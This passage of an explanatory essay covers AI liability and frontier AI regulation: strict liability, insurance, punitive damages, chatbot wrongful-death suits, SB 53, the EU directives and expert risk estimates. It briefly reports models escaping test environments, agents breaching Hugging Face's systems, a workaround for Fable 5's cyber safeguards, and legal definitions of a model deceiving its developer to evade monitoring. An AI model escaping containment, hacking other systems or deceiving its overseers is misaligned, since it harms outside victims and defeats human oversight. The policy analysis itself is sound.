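Strict liability removes that question. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people carry them out carefully. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. Suppose a company has taken every known precaution and a 1 percent chance of $2 billion in harm remains. The company would owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it faces an expected bill of $20 million,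 so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on inventing a better precaution, and to ask whether the model is worth building at all.

Product liability covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Lawyers often call it strict, but in design disputes many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is much like asking whether the company was negligent. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medication that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result. They cite OpenAI's published rules to argue that a safer design was feasible. Under those rules, users cannot override ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less force. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains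 the family's argument that the company knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Audits and incident reports can work before anyone has been hurt. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted auditors on site from the start of a model's development, with access to its internal workings and permission to train it further, because further training can reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining an "incident" as any event that weakens a claim in a safety case written with national security in mind. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. If a company had claimed that its test environment was sealed, it would have to report a model's escape even if the model did no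 damage. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

Whistleblower protection depends on the other duties. The right-to-warn signers pointed out that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal. If a law requires a safety case, an employee who reveals that the company skipped it is reporting a violation. Several US states have enacted some mixture of reporting, auditing and whistleblower rules.

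### When a company is worth less than the harm it could do

Even perfect courts applying strict liability would leave a gap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Let p be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, H the harm in dollars, and V the value of the company. Then

society's expected loss = p × H

the company's expected bill = p × (the smaller of H and V)

A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk entirely would be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent twice its cost in expected harm. But the company would spend $500 million to save $100 million, so on these numbers it would decline.

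The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $500 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth far more than that, but a start-up valued at $1 billion would face an expected bill of $1 million. The gap between society's expected loss and the company's expected bill also widens as the harm grows. If the catastrophe cost $10 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $10 billion, while the $100 billion company's bill would stay at $100 million. For extinction the bill is zero, because nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, where ordinary liability has the least effect.

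Real executives also care about their reputations, their freedom and other people's lives, so the arithmetic shows only what the legal incentive contributes.

Character.AI is a small-scale example of a defendant running short of money. The start-up, which lets people talk to invented characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. Families in several states then sued it over harm to their children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In early 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of those suits. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, and it hopes to resolve the remaining private lawsuits and government investigations in bankruptcy court, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.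 Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are among the states that have sued it, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. Any money they win may have to come from the company's remaining assets.

### Insurance and damages for near misses

Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to the company's own. If the law in the example required cover for harm above the first $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million for each $100 billion of cover. With $400 billion of cover, the premium and the company's own expected bill would total $500 million, the price of the precaution. With more cover, the company would save money by buying the precaution, provided the insurer noticed and lowered the premium.

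That proviso matters because insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are none of this kind. They would need something like the auditors' access to tell a careful company from a careless one. And $400 billion is far more than any single insurer could pay. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk Weil gave in February, describes his current proposal, which includes strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risk that nobody can insure.

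Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, normally meant to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would instead use them to charge a company for disasters its AI system risked causing. If the system caused a smaller accident that the company could afford to pay for, the court would add damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct risked. The company would have to pay before such a disaster happened, because afterwards there might be no company to pay or court to collect.

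The same example shows how large such a charge would be. Without insurance, the company would leave $900 billion of the $1 trillion harm unpaid, or an expected $900 million at odds of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the same carelessness has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a smaller accident first. The court would then have to add $18 billion to the damages for that accident, since a twentieth of $18 billion is $900 million. The company can pay $18 billion. Its total expected bill is now $1 billion, so it buys the $500 million precaution.

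The method fails if accidents are too rare. A company with only $100 billion to lose would need to face at least a 0.4 percent chance of a punishable accident, four times the chance of the catastrophe itself, before the precaution became worthwhile. If AI systems can behave well until they are powerful enough to take over, as many people who worry about a takeover expect, there may be no such accident to punish.

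There were near misses in the summer of 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that the damage was apparently limited but that the models showed skills that could enable far more harmful attacks. Under ordinary rules, a victim such as Hugging Face could seek compensation for its own losses, which would be trivial to a company of OpenAI's size. Weil's rule would let a court also consider harm that might have occurred but didn't.

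The second weakness Weil finds in current law is that it limits punitive damages, so American courts could not simply start doing this. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. If the accident in the example did $10 million in damage, an $18 billion award would be 1,800 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If it settled on 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall to $1.8 billion. At 1 in 100, it would be $180 billion, more than the company is worth. Christiano concedes that no quantitative model lies behind such estimates, so opposing experts could easily disagree by that much.

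### Causation, open models and small firms

An injured person must normally prove that the defendant caused the harm. This is difficult when a criminal used the defendant's AI system to commit the crime. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone puts factual information to criminal use (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A company sued over a biological attack would presumably argue the same, and might add that the attacker could have used a library or a rival's model.

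The objection is weaker for loss of control. When an agent breaks into another company's systems on its own, no human criminal chose to do it, and the developer's logs may record each step. Causation could still be hard to prove if the agent erased its traces or several companies' agents were involved. But a liability rule limited to what AI systems do without instruction would avoid much of the dispute about who was responsible.

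Open models also complicate liability, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall them, see how people use them, or stop others from removing the safeguards. Making the developer strictly liable for every later use could stop any company with enough money to be worth suing from releasing open models. Someone who thinks the risk is catastrophic may consider this the right result, since a company should not distribute a dangerous model it cannot control. But it would hurt researchers and small businesses that use open models harmlessly, while developers beyond the reach of the courts could keep publishing.

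As a compromise, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

Small firms have long objected to proposed liability laws, and compulsory insurance could keep some of them out of the market. They also have the least to lose from causing a disaster. Weil proposes tying the required insurance to what a model can do rather than to who makes it. A two-person company would need little or no cover for a harmless model, but a great deal for one that could help design a pathogen, and it might not be able to get that much.

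Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law has a limited ability to govern frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that the basic problem is the risk companies impose on outsiders, and that liability addresses it directly by making the companies bear the cost. He has a point, because a regulator must work out which precautions to demand, whereas a company facing the full cost of its risks would look for them itself. But liability works only on a company that expects to be solvent and in court afterwards. For a disaster that comes without a smaller accident first, a regulator has to be able to stop the company beforehand.

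### What European law will cover

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws it had planned. The directive would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

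The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Since AI companies update their products frequently, few popular chatbots are likely to remain under the old rules for long.

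Injured people will not have to prove fault. A court may presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, and it can order a company to hand over evidence in an understandable form. These rules partly address the causation problem, at least for a person harmed by one identifiable product.

Two features make the directive much less useful against a catastrophe. First, only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. Second, the development risk defense lets a manufacturer escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could try this defense after an AI misbehaves in a new way, and it is nearly the opposite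 of what Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues asked for in 2023. Member states have some freedom to exclude the defense. Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it for most products.

A directive applies to companies through national law, and most governments were late in adopting the necessary laws. By the end of the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

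### American bills and the chatbot lawsuits

U.S. senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue over defects. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their systems if the developers published enough information about those systems. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

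American judges are applying existing law to AI, mostly in cases about chatbots and mental health. The first prominent case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court determined the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, describes the question as still open. Both readings are understandable because the judge ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The case then settled before a jury could weigh the evidence.

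The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco, where a court agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI. The request for coordination discussed eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. More suits have followed, including those filed in October by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and others. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

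One of the 12 cases concerns Suzanne Adams, who was not the user. Her son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it in April, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame. Her estate's case is relevant to catastrophic risk because most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who had never used the company's product or agreed to its terms.

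The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the same question about an attack with more victims. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in that Canadian town, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs, who include the government of British Columbia, allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says the account's activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

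In November the company asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, and that OpenAI has no duty to warn third parties because neither the company nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. California imposes such a duty on psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone. On 17 December the judge will hear OpenAI's separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia. If the plaintiffs win on the duty to warn, AI companies will have a strong reason to watch their users more closely and report more of them, which may prevent some violence but would considerably reduce privacy.

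### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough can point to its results so far. Garcia got past the first motions without an AI statute, and she and several other families obtained settlements. States are also using laws against deceptive marketing. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight attorneys general sued the company, alleging that its advertising called ChatGPT safe even though the design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

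Those suits cover more than chatbot conversations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states also complain about "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. If it succeeds, a state will have used existing law to penalize a near miss. Consumer law is poorly suited to this, though, because the states' main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety. A company that openly described its agents as dangerous would be harder to sue on that ground, even though its agents would be no safer.

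No appeals court has settled the main questions in the chatbot cases: whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, and whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a company's own model generates. This uncertainty weakens the incentive even before any court rules. If the company in the worked example thought it had an even chance of escaping liability on one of these grounds, its expected bill would drop from $100 million to $50 million.

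The courts are also slow compared with the dates in the warnings. Garcia's suit took more than a year to settle and produced no judgment on the merits. National Law Review's contributor expects the open questions to reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. Christiano's timeline of six to 18 months could easily run out before then. A statute that made liability certain could influence companies sooner, since they would adjust to the damages they expected to owe without waiting for a trial, but it would do so only for harms whose damages they could afford.

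Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act is regulation, so it does not require a victim to sue. Whether she is right depends on what regulators can require of a company before anything goes wrong, and on whether they use those powers.

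## What governments have done about frontier AI since 2023

On paper, the European Commission has more power over frontier developers than any American agency has under an AI-specific law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer must normally also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict or recall a model.

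In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but it left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. A larger gap is that the duties for these models mainly apply to those on the European market. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers may have few obligations to the Commission, and some of the models that broke out of tests in 2026 were internal. The EU's leaders also worry about falling behind. Competitiveness came first on the agenda when they met in Dublin on 13 November for their first AI summit, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

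### California's first attempt

Congress has passed no comparable law, so the main American statutes come from the states. California state senator Scott Wiener made the first serious attempt in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, as well as versions that others had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

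The California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A new state board would have overseen frontier models. The bill therefore met the 2023 pause letter's requests for a dedicated regulator and for liability.

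Experts lobbied for and against the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that it was the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies later asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, partly because they expected it to damage open models and academic research. Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous," as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and Musk supported it while the California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

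Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

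On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing in part that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. If they are, that is a reason to regulate both. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires less of those companies than SB 1047 would have.

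### What SB 53 demands

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it, which makes a company's own safety policy legally binding. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its model weights and decides whether a model is safe enough to release or use extensively inside the company. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives California information about internal models that Europe may not get.

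A company can now face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a safety rule it has published. However, companies write these rules themselves and can make them vague enough to be hard to break. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes it harder for companies to cover up failures, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law does not require outside testing. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report how far they took part in assessing each new model, but it could report that they took no part. The bill still included independent audits when Stanford Law School (2025) analyzed it in August 2025, but lawmakers removed them before the final vote.

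Incident reporting is mandatory. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
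- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Hugging Face breach did too little harm to fall under any of the first three categories, so California could have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes. Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes many near misses, which could give regulators some of the most useful warnings.

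The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027. That falls short of the public reports that scientists requested in October 2026.

The whistleblower rules come closer to what the right-to-warn signers requested. A company may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If a worker shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker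 anyway.

But SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which focuses on illegal conduct, a focus the signers had criticized. SB 53 also doesn't give staff a right to raise concerns in public.

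Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking SB 53's safety and reporting rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union could fine the same company up to €15 million. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the legislative analysis.

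### New York, Illinois and the threat of preemption

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it was finalized. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that the agreed maximums were $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

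New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it and can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A company that has already reported to New York gains little by waiting to tell California, so the shorter deadline may become the standard in both states.

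Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to adopt this requirement, which California dropped.

The federal government may still override these laws. Hochul approved the RAISE Act a week after Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money from states. The department has since joined a suit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily preempt some state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

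### Two executive orders

President Joe Biden issued the first federal rules for frontier models in an executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for willfully withholding information. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

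On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," whom they choose together with the government. This limited release could come well before the public one.

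The order partly meets the request for government testing, but it does not require any test for loss of control, and companies that decline to take part face no penalty. It also states that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

### How the government took two models offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

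The government apparently feared misuse after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the danger was.

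Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, calls the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point.

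Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. Officials normally use them to keep a product from particular countries, buyers or uses, but the Atlantic Council notes that this order suspended a service for every foreign national. The department reportedly relied on rules about foreign military intelligence, and nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The penalties are much heavier than under the state AI laws, with up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

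On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The general release had to wait until the administration approved it in July. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion in June. Both have a strong case, since a company that has watched a rival lose its main product overnight will find it hard to refuse a request. But a normal licensing system has published conditions that a company can try to meet. According to Conner's *The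 Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finished its framework for early access in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October.

Governments can publish their rules for AI even if they need to keep their testing methods secret. For decades, export regulations stated which encryption strengths they covered while the government's assessment methods remained classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI, with a public capability threshold and classified tests. Anthropic also asked for a transparent process set out in statute. In June, officials showed that they can take a model offline within hours, but not that they can judge which models are dangerous. The scientists who asked for safety cases wanted that judgment to come first.

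### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The six were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. News reports call the two-page document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also gives the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

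Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
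4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord raises the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time," but it contains no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding." He spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it. Companies had already taken or promised some of the measures, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

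A company that promises to use an outside auditor goes beyond what California requires. If it wrote that promise into its SB 53 framework, the state could penalize it for breaking the promise. Otherwise, the company could drop the auditor next year and suffer only damage to its reputation.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. For a first offense, the agency can usually order a company to change its conduct but not fine it.

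Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed the accord, according to Duball. De Mooy describes one bill that would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and another that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would also pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and the president would presumably veto it, since he says he will never stifle the technology.

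### China and international promises

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots and put them through a security assessment before launch. This is closer to licensing than anything in American law, although the assessment deals largely with what a chatbot may say. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The announcement created no legal duties, and the agency did not specify whether the standards would deal with loss of control.

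International action has consisted of promises. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but did not agree on a deadline, a common risk limit or penalties. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Even if they finish on time, it will be about a year after the deadline in the red-lines call.

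### Did the letters cause the laws?

Timing alone cannot show that an appeal led to a law. US state legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, so a similar bill soon follows almost any letter. An appeal and a government measure can also have the same cause. The Hugging Face breach prompted the appeals of 2026 and probably also explains why the White House accord mentions models that hack into other systems. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier," cannot have prompted Trump's June order, which came eight weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress attributes the order to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities became public in April.

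The pause letter probably added urgency to work already under way on the EU's AI Act. EU governments had agreed in 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT had since made the subject hard to ignore. In April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded with their own open letter. They disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for such models in the Act. The final law includes them.

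In SB 53's official findings, California's legislators cite expert advice from testimony at their own hearings and from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but no open letter. Newsom commissioned that report when he vetoed SB 1047, and Li, who had opposed the bill, helped lead the report. A statement in another California Legislature analysis credits the report with one provision, which would have let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covered. That provision was dropped, and under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

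The experts who supported SB 1047 may still have influenced SB 53 indirectly, because Newsom might not have commissioned the report without a prominent bill to veto. But the report influenced SB 53 more directly than their letters did. The companies' objections may explain why both California and New York cut their maximum penalties so sharply.

As of early December 2026, the main requests stand as follows:

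| Request | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Absent from statute; early government access is officially voluntary | Law in China for many public chatbots; absent in the EU, though the Commission can have a model recalled |
| Outside testing | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028; voluntary under the White House accord | Law in the EU requires testing, but not always by outsiders; voluntary under the Paris Call |
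| Incident reporting | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Law in the EU |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California, mainly for safety staff | Law in the EU, for reports of violations |
| International body | Absent | Absent |
| Pause | Absent; a bill is before Congress | Absent |

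## Dated warnings from named experts

Whether these measures come in time depends on when the danger arrives, and most of the dates in public debate come from a few named people. Each of their statements is evidence of what an informed person believed on a particular day. A reader needs to know the event, the period, the probability, the conditions attached and the speaker's position, but news reports often give only the period.

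### Hinton's estimates since 2023

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he revised his estimate of when AI would become smarter than people. He had assumed it was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might take only five to 20. Kurir's *Kum AI-a šokirao svet* still reported that range in August 2025.

His best-known estimate, from December 2024, is a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), which relays a Guardian report, adds that he had previously put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent. In the same interview he said most experts expected AI to become smarter than people, probably within 20 years, which would be at least a decade before his thirty-year period ends.

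Hinton has since given similar estimates for other outcomes and periods. In Las Vegas in August 2025, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity if people did not change how they develop and control it. Kurir reports no deadline for this estimate. Speaking to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20 percent within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, but warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings." In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he was echoing Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had just put the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years.

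If Hinton accepted Hubinger's ten-year period as well as the 10 percent, he now puts the annual risk at about 1.05 percent, between 1.4 and three times what he implied in 2024. But Semafor does not quote him giving a time period. Hinton also calls his numbers gut feelings, so he may use "10 percent" mainly to mean that the risk is serious, in which case converting it to an annual rate reads too much into it.

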